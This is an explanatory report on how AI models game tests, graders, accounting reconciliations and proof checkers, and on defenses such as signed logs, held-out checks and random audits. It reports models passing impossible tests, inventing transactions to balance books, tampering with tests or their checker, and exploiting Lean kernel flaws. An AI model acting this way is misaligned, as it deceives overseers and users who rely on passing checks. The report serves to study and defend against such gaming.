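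A checker's detection rate can also fall when a stronger model writes the answers, even if that model wasn't trained against the checker. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, one AI checker's detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. Gupta and Joshi point out that most published error rates may understate how often a model in training will find a flaw in the checker, because they come from fixed sets of outputs, although nobody has measured this directly.

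### When the specification is too weak

Gupta and Joshi report that a program searching for gaps in software tests found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled problems from SWE-bench Verified. That figure measures how often gaming was possible. A separate study used scripts to grade 13 frontier models on their work with software tools, and the models exploited the scripts in 0% to 22.3% of cases.

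To measure gaming more precisely, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. It changed the tests to contradict the written task and told the models to follow the written task, so any model that passed the tests must have violated the written task. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) used the smaller of these problems to test newer models.

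| Model | Type of task | Tests | Share of impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Large software projects | One wrong test | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Large software projects | Contradictory tests | 54% |
| GPT-5 | Small problems | One wrong test | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Small problems | One wrong test | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Small problems | One wrong test | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Small problems | One wrong test | 3.3% |

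The results for GPT-5 and the Claude models aren't directly comparable, because the instructions and tools differed. But Ghosh tested the three Claude models under the same conditions, and the middle model gamed the tests far more often than the strongest or the weakest. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model's general ability predicts how often it will game a test.

Models sometimes game tests from the start rather than as a last resort. In 16 of the 55 cases Ghosh examined, the model wrote its first version of the program to get past the faulty test, before it had run any tests. The number of failed attempts didn't predict which runs would end in gaming. However, Zhong and colleagues found that giving models several attempts, with feedback on the failed tests, raised the average gaming rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38% and the honest success rate on ordinary tasks from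 80% to 83%.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that a model can complete honestly. Agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, such as sorting and filtering in a database, but not the tests that combined those features. Nearly all of the agents passed almost every visible test, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in program size.

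Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, another name for gaming. That label is too broad, because an agent can honestly try to build a database and still fail to make its parts work together. Some failures were deliberate exploits, but the gap alone doesn't show how many. Either way, an overseer who relies on the visible tests sees them pass even though the software doesn't work.

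### When the model writes both sides of the comparison

Accounts have to add up, but a model that writes the entries can make them add up. In 2025, Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, tested this with AccountingBench, in which models kept a real software company's books for a year. At the end of each month, the models had to pass reconciliation checks, which compare the books with other records, such as bank statements.

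According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the human accountants' after the first month. Later, their balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, yet the models had kept passing the checks. A discussion on frontpage quotes Penrose's explanation that there were ways to get around the check, such as inventing transactions or adding unrelated ones until the numbers matched. The instructions explicitly forbade this.

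False entries account for only part of the 15%, because the models also misclassified real transactions and then built on their mistakes. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better, but the check has the same weakness with any model. If the books are $1,800 short of the bank balance, a single entry for $1,800 makes them match, whatever caused the difference.

Adding more totals helps less than it seems. The repair firm's four invoices had twelve entries, four row totals and three column totals. The row totals and the column totals must add up to the same amount, so only six of the seven are independent. An agent that can see all seven totals could choose six entries freely and adjust the other six to match.

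A model also writes the report on its own work, but the report can still be useful. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gamed the tests 52 times without mentioning it while they worked. When Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the model had changed and why, the models admitted it in all 55 reports on gamed tasks, including three from Haiku 5.5. Asking for this report takes almost no effort, but if developers rewarded models for reports that please the reader, models might learn to leave the admission out.

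### When the checker has a flaw

AI judges can accept answers that have no content. Gupta and Joshi report that such answers fooled Llama 3 70B 80.6% of the time on average and OpenAI's o1 6.0% of the time, though both models date from 2024. In Ghosh's tests, Sonnet 5.5 detected all 140 attempts to game a task, many of them disguised, and raised no false alarms on 20 decoys. But Ghosh wrote those attempts in advance, and training a model against Sonnet's verdicts might produce attempts that are harder to detect.

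A model that can change its checker may not need to find a flaw in it. Gupta and Joshi describe one experiment in which the small model Phi-4-mini learned to interfere with its checker in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

Proof checkers are much harder to fool. But according to excerpts skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the Lean kernel bug described earlier let an AI-assisted false proof pass in July 2026, and the developers fixed the bug within days.

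### Can a model game a sound proof?

Gupta and Joshi cite a survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that rewards from formal checks effectively eliminate gaming, because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

The check is reliable for the property that the specification states. If the manager fixes the specification that the scheduling program must never spend more than the balance, and the trusted base has no flaw, the agent can pass only with a program that never overspends. Training the agent against this check therefore can't reduce the rate at which the check detects overspending.

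The argument fails for anything the specification leaves out. A program that pays the easy invoices and ignores every disputed one never overspends or pays an invoice twice. If the developers also reward the agent for finishing quickly, training may favor such a program over one that handles disputes properly. The manager could add a rule that the program must pay every valid invoice by its due date, but someone still has to define a valid invoice, and the agent may gain by classifying disputed ones as invalid.

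Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible defects and mechanically proved 398 of them. Some problem statements were trivially true, so a model could earn credit without solving the intended problem. In one system, AI translated answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them, but only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were correct. If those errors came from the translation, even a perfect proof-checking kernel wouldn't fix them.

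### Letting trusted code compute the redundant part

The simplest defense is to stop the model from writing both of the values that a check compares. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* describes FinBalance, a test in which models turn documents into accounting entries and a balance sheet. The models' balance sheets differed significantly from those that code computed from the same models' entries. Having code compute the balance sheet removes this discrepancy.

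This defense assumes that the model can't control the code's inputs. If the agent can invent a transaction, the trusted code will include it in the total. In the accounts department, the code should therefore take each transaction directly from the bank's records and let the agent decide only which invoice the transaction belongs to. The agent could still match a payment to the wrong invoice, but it couldn't invent an $1,800 payment to balance the books.

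The same principle applies to records of the agent's work. Ghosh kept a signed log outside the agents' environment. Only this log revealed that Sonnet 5.5 had tampered with a test and then restored it in three runs. In a demonstration with a scripted agent, a judge missed a leaked password after the agent altered its own transcript, but the outside log still recorded the leak. Sonnet 5.5 never tried to alter its transcript in 40 runs, but with so few runs the true rate of attempts could be as high as 8.8%.

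A trustworthy log still needs someone or something to interpret it. Fixed rules applied mainly to the log and the changed files caught only 27 of the 55 gamed tasks. An AI judge caught all 55 and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, some of which contained real rule violations. The log protects an overseer only if the computer that keeps it and the keys used to sign it are secure.

### Broken answers and independent checkers

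Testing a specification with deliberately broken answers can expose its weaknesses before a model finds them. This defense relies on the person writing those answers to think of the same gaps the model will find. A specification that rejects 50 broken programs may accept the 51st, and training can produce far more varied answers than a short list contains. In the search for incorrect fixes that Gupta and Joshi describe, a single attempt succeeded on 18.4% of the problems and repeated attempts succeeded on 28.5%, so someone who stopped after one attempt would miss many weak tests.

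Closing a gap in a check can also make it reject correct answers. When AI models wrote extra tests to block the incorrect fixes, 61.9% of those tests wrongly rejected the official fix. Overseers therefore need to run the check on correct answers as well as broken ones, preferably including correct answers that look different from the official one.

Overseers who use several independently written proof checkers assume that no false proof will pass all of them. But one can pass if the checkers share a flaw, or if it exploits a different flaw in each, as a single proof could with the July bugs in Lean and nanoda.

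This defense has recently had mixed results in Lean. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more flaws, which OpenAI's internal models found and Lean's developers fixed by mid-September. An OpenAI agent developed two false proofs from one flaw, and nanoda caught both. But nanoda accepted a false proof based on another flaw, which the developers believe a third checker, lean4lean, doesn't have. The remaining flaw was in the software that Lean's kernel runs on, so it didn't affect checkers built on different software.

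All three flaws required specially constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. An overseer should probably treat an AI system trained to pass the check as an untrusted source. Formally verifying the checkers would also help. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, says in the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that two checkers are already verified and a third is coming soon. AI can also help find flaws before anyone exploits them. GPT-5.6 Sol did this with another kernel flaw, which *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) fixed on July 22.

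### Keeping some checks out of training

A model gets no reward for exploiting flaws in a check that is not used in training. Such a check can also reveal whether the model has learned to exploit the check used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two AI judges, each used to score a model's medical and scientific answers during training. The weaker judge agreed with a panel of stronger judges 76% to 82% of the time, and the better one agreed 92% of the time. The panel's separate verdicts showed that the better judge reduced gaming, but throughout training it still gave credit that the panel would have refused.

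This defense works only if the developers keep the separate check out of both training and model selection. Suppose they train twenty versions of the payment agent and release the one that scores best on a hidden check. No version learned from that check, but the selection favors any version that happens to exploit its flaws. The same happens more slowly if the developers look at the hidden results after each round and adjust the training until the scores improve. They need a fresh check for the final decision.

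Zhong and colleagues found that hiding tests from an agent while it works brought the gaming rate on impossible tasks close to zero, but models also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback. Giving models read-only access to the tests preserved their performance on ordinary tasks but stopped only some of the gaming. A compromise, which Zhao and colleagues used, is to show the agent some tests and keep others for the final check.

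### Honest exits, announced reviews and random audits

Models game fewer tests when they have an acceptable way to report a problem. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help if a task contained an error. On large projects with contradictory tests, this lowered GPT-5's gaming rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The defense depends on stopping being worth more to the model than passing dishonestly. If developers treat every request for help as a failure during training, the model may learn not to ask.

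Instructions can help too. On small problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 92% with the loosest instructions to 1% with instructions to stop and explain any faulty test. Ghosh added a single sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions and measured the effect on 60 tasks with one wrong test:

| Added sentence | Tasks gamed |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
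| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Don't write special cases to pass tests | 1 |

The model's performance on 30 ordinary tasks hardly changed. Since the plain rule worked best, the model may have responded to a reminder of what the user wanted rather than to the prospect of being caught. When Ghosh offered Sonnet a tool described as unrecorded, it didn't use the tool to game the check. But these results cover one model and small programming problems, and a model trained hard to pass checks may respond less.

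An announced review is more credible if people carry it out. Suppose the manager rereads 50 of the 990 accepted reports in the earlier example, which takes 25 hours. If 50 of the 990 are wrong, the sample has about a 93% chance of including at least one. If only five are wrong, the chance is about 23%. Random audits are therefore good at revealing a widespread habit but poor at finding rare errors.

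The calculation assumes that the manager recognizes every wrong report in the sample. If the manager notices only half of them, the chance of discovering the widespread problem falls from 93% to about 72%. The agent also mustn't be able to predict which reports the manager will read, so the manager should choose them at random after the agent has submitted them all.
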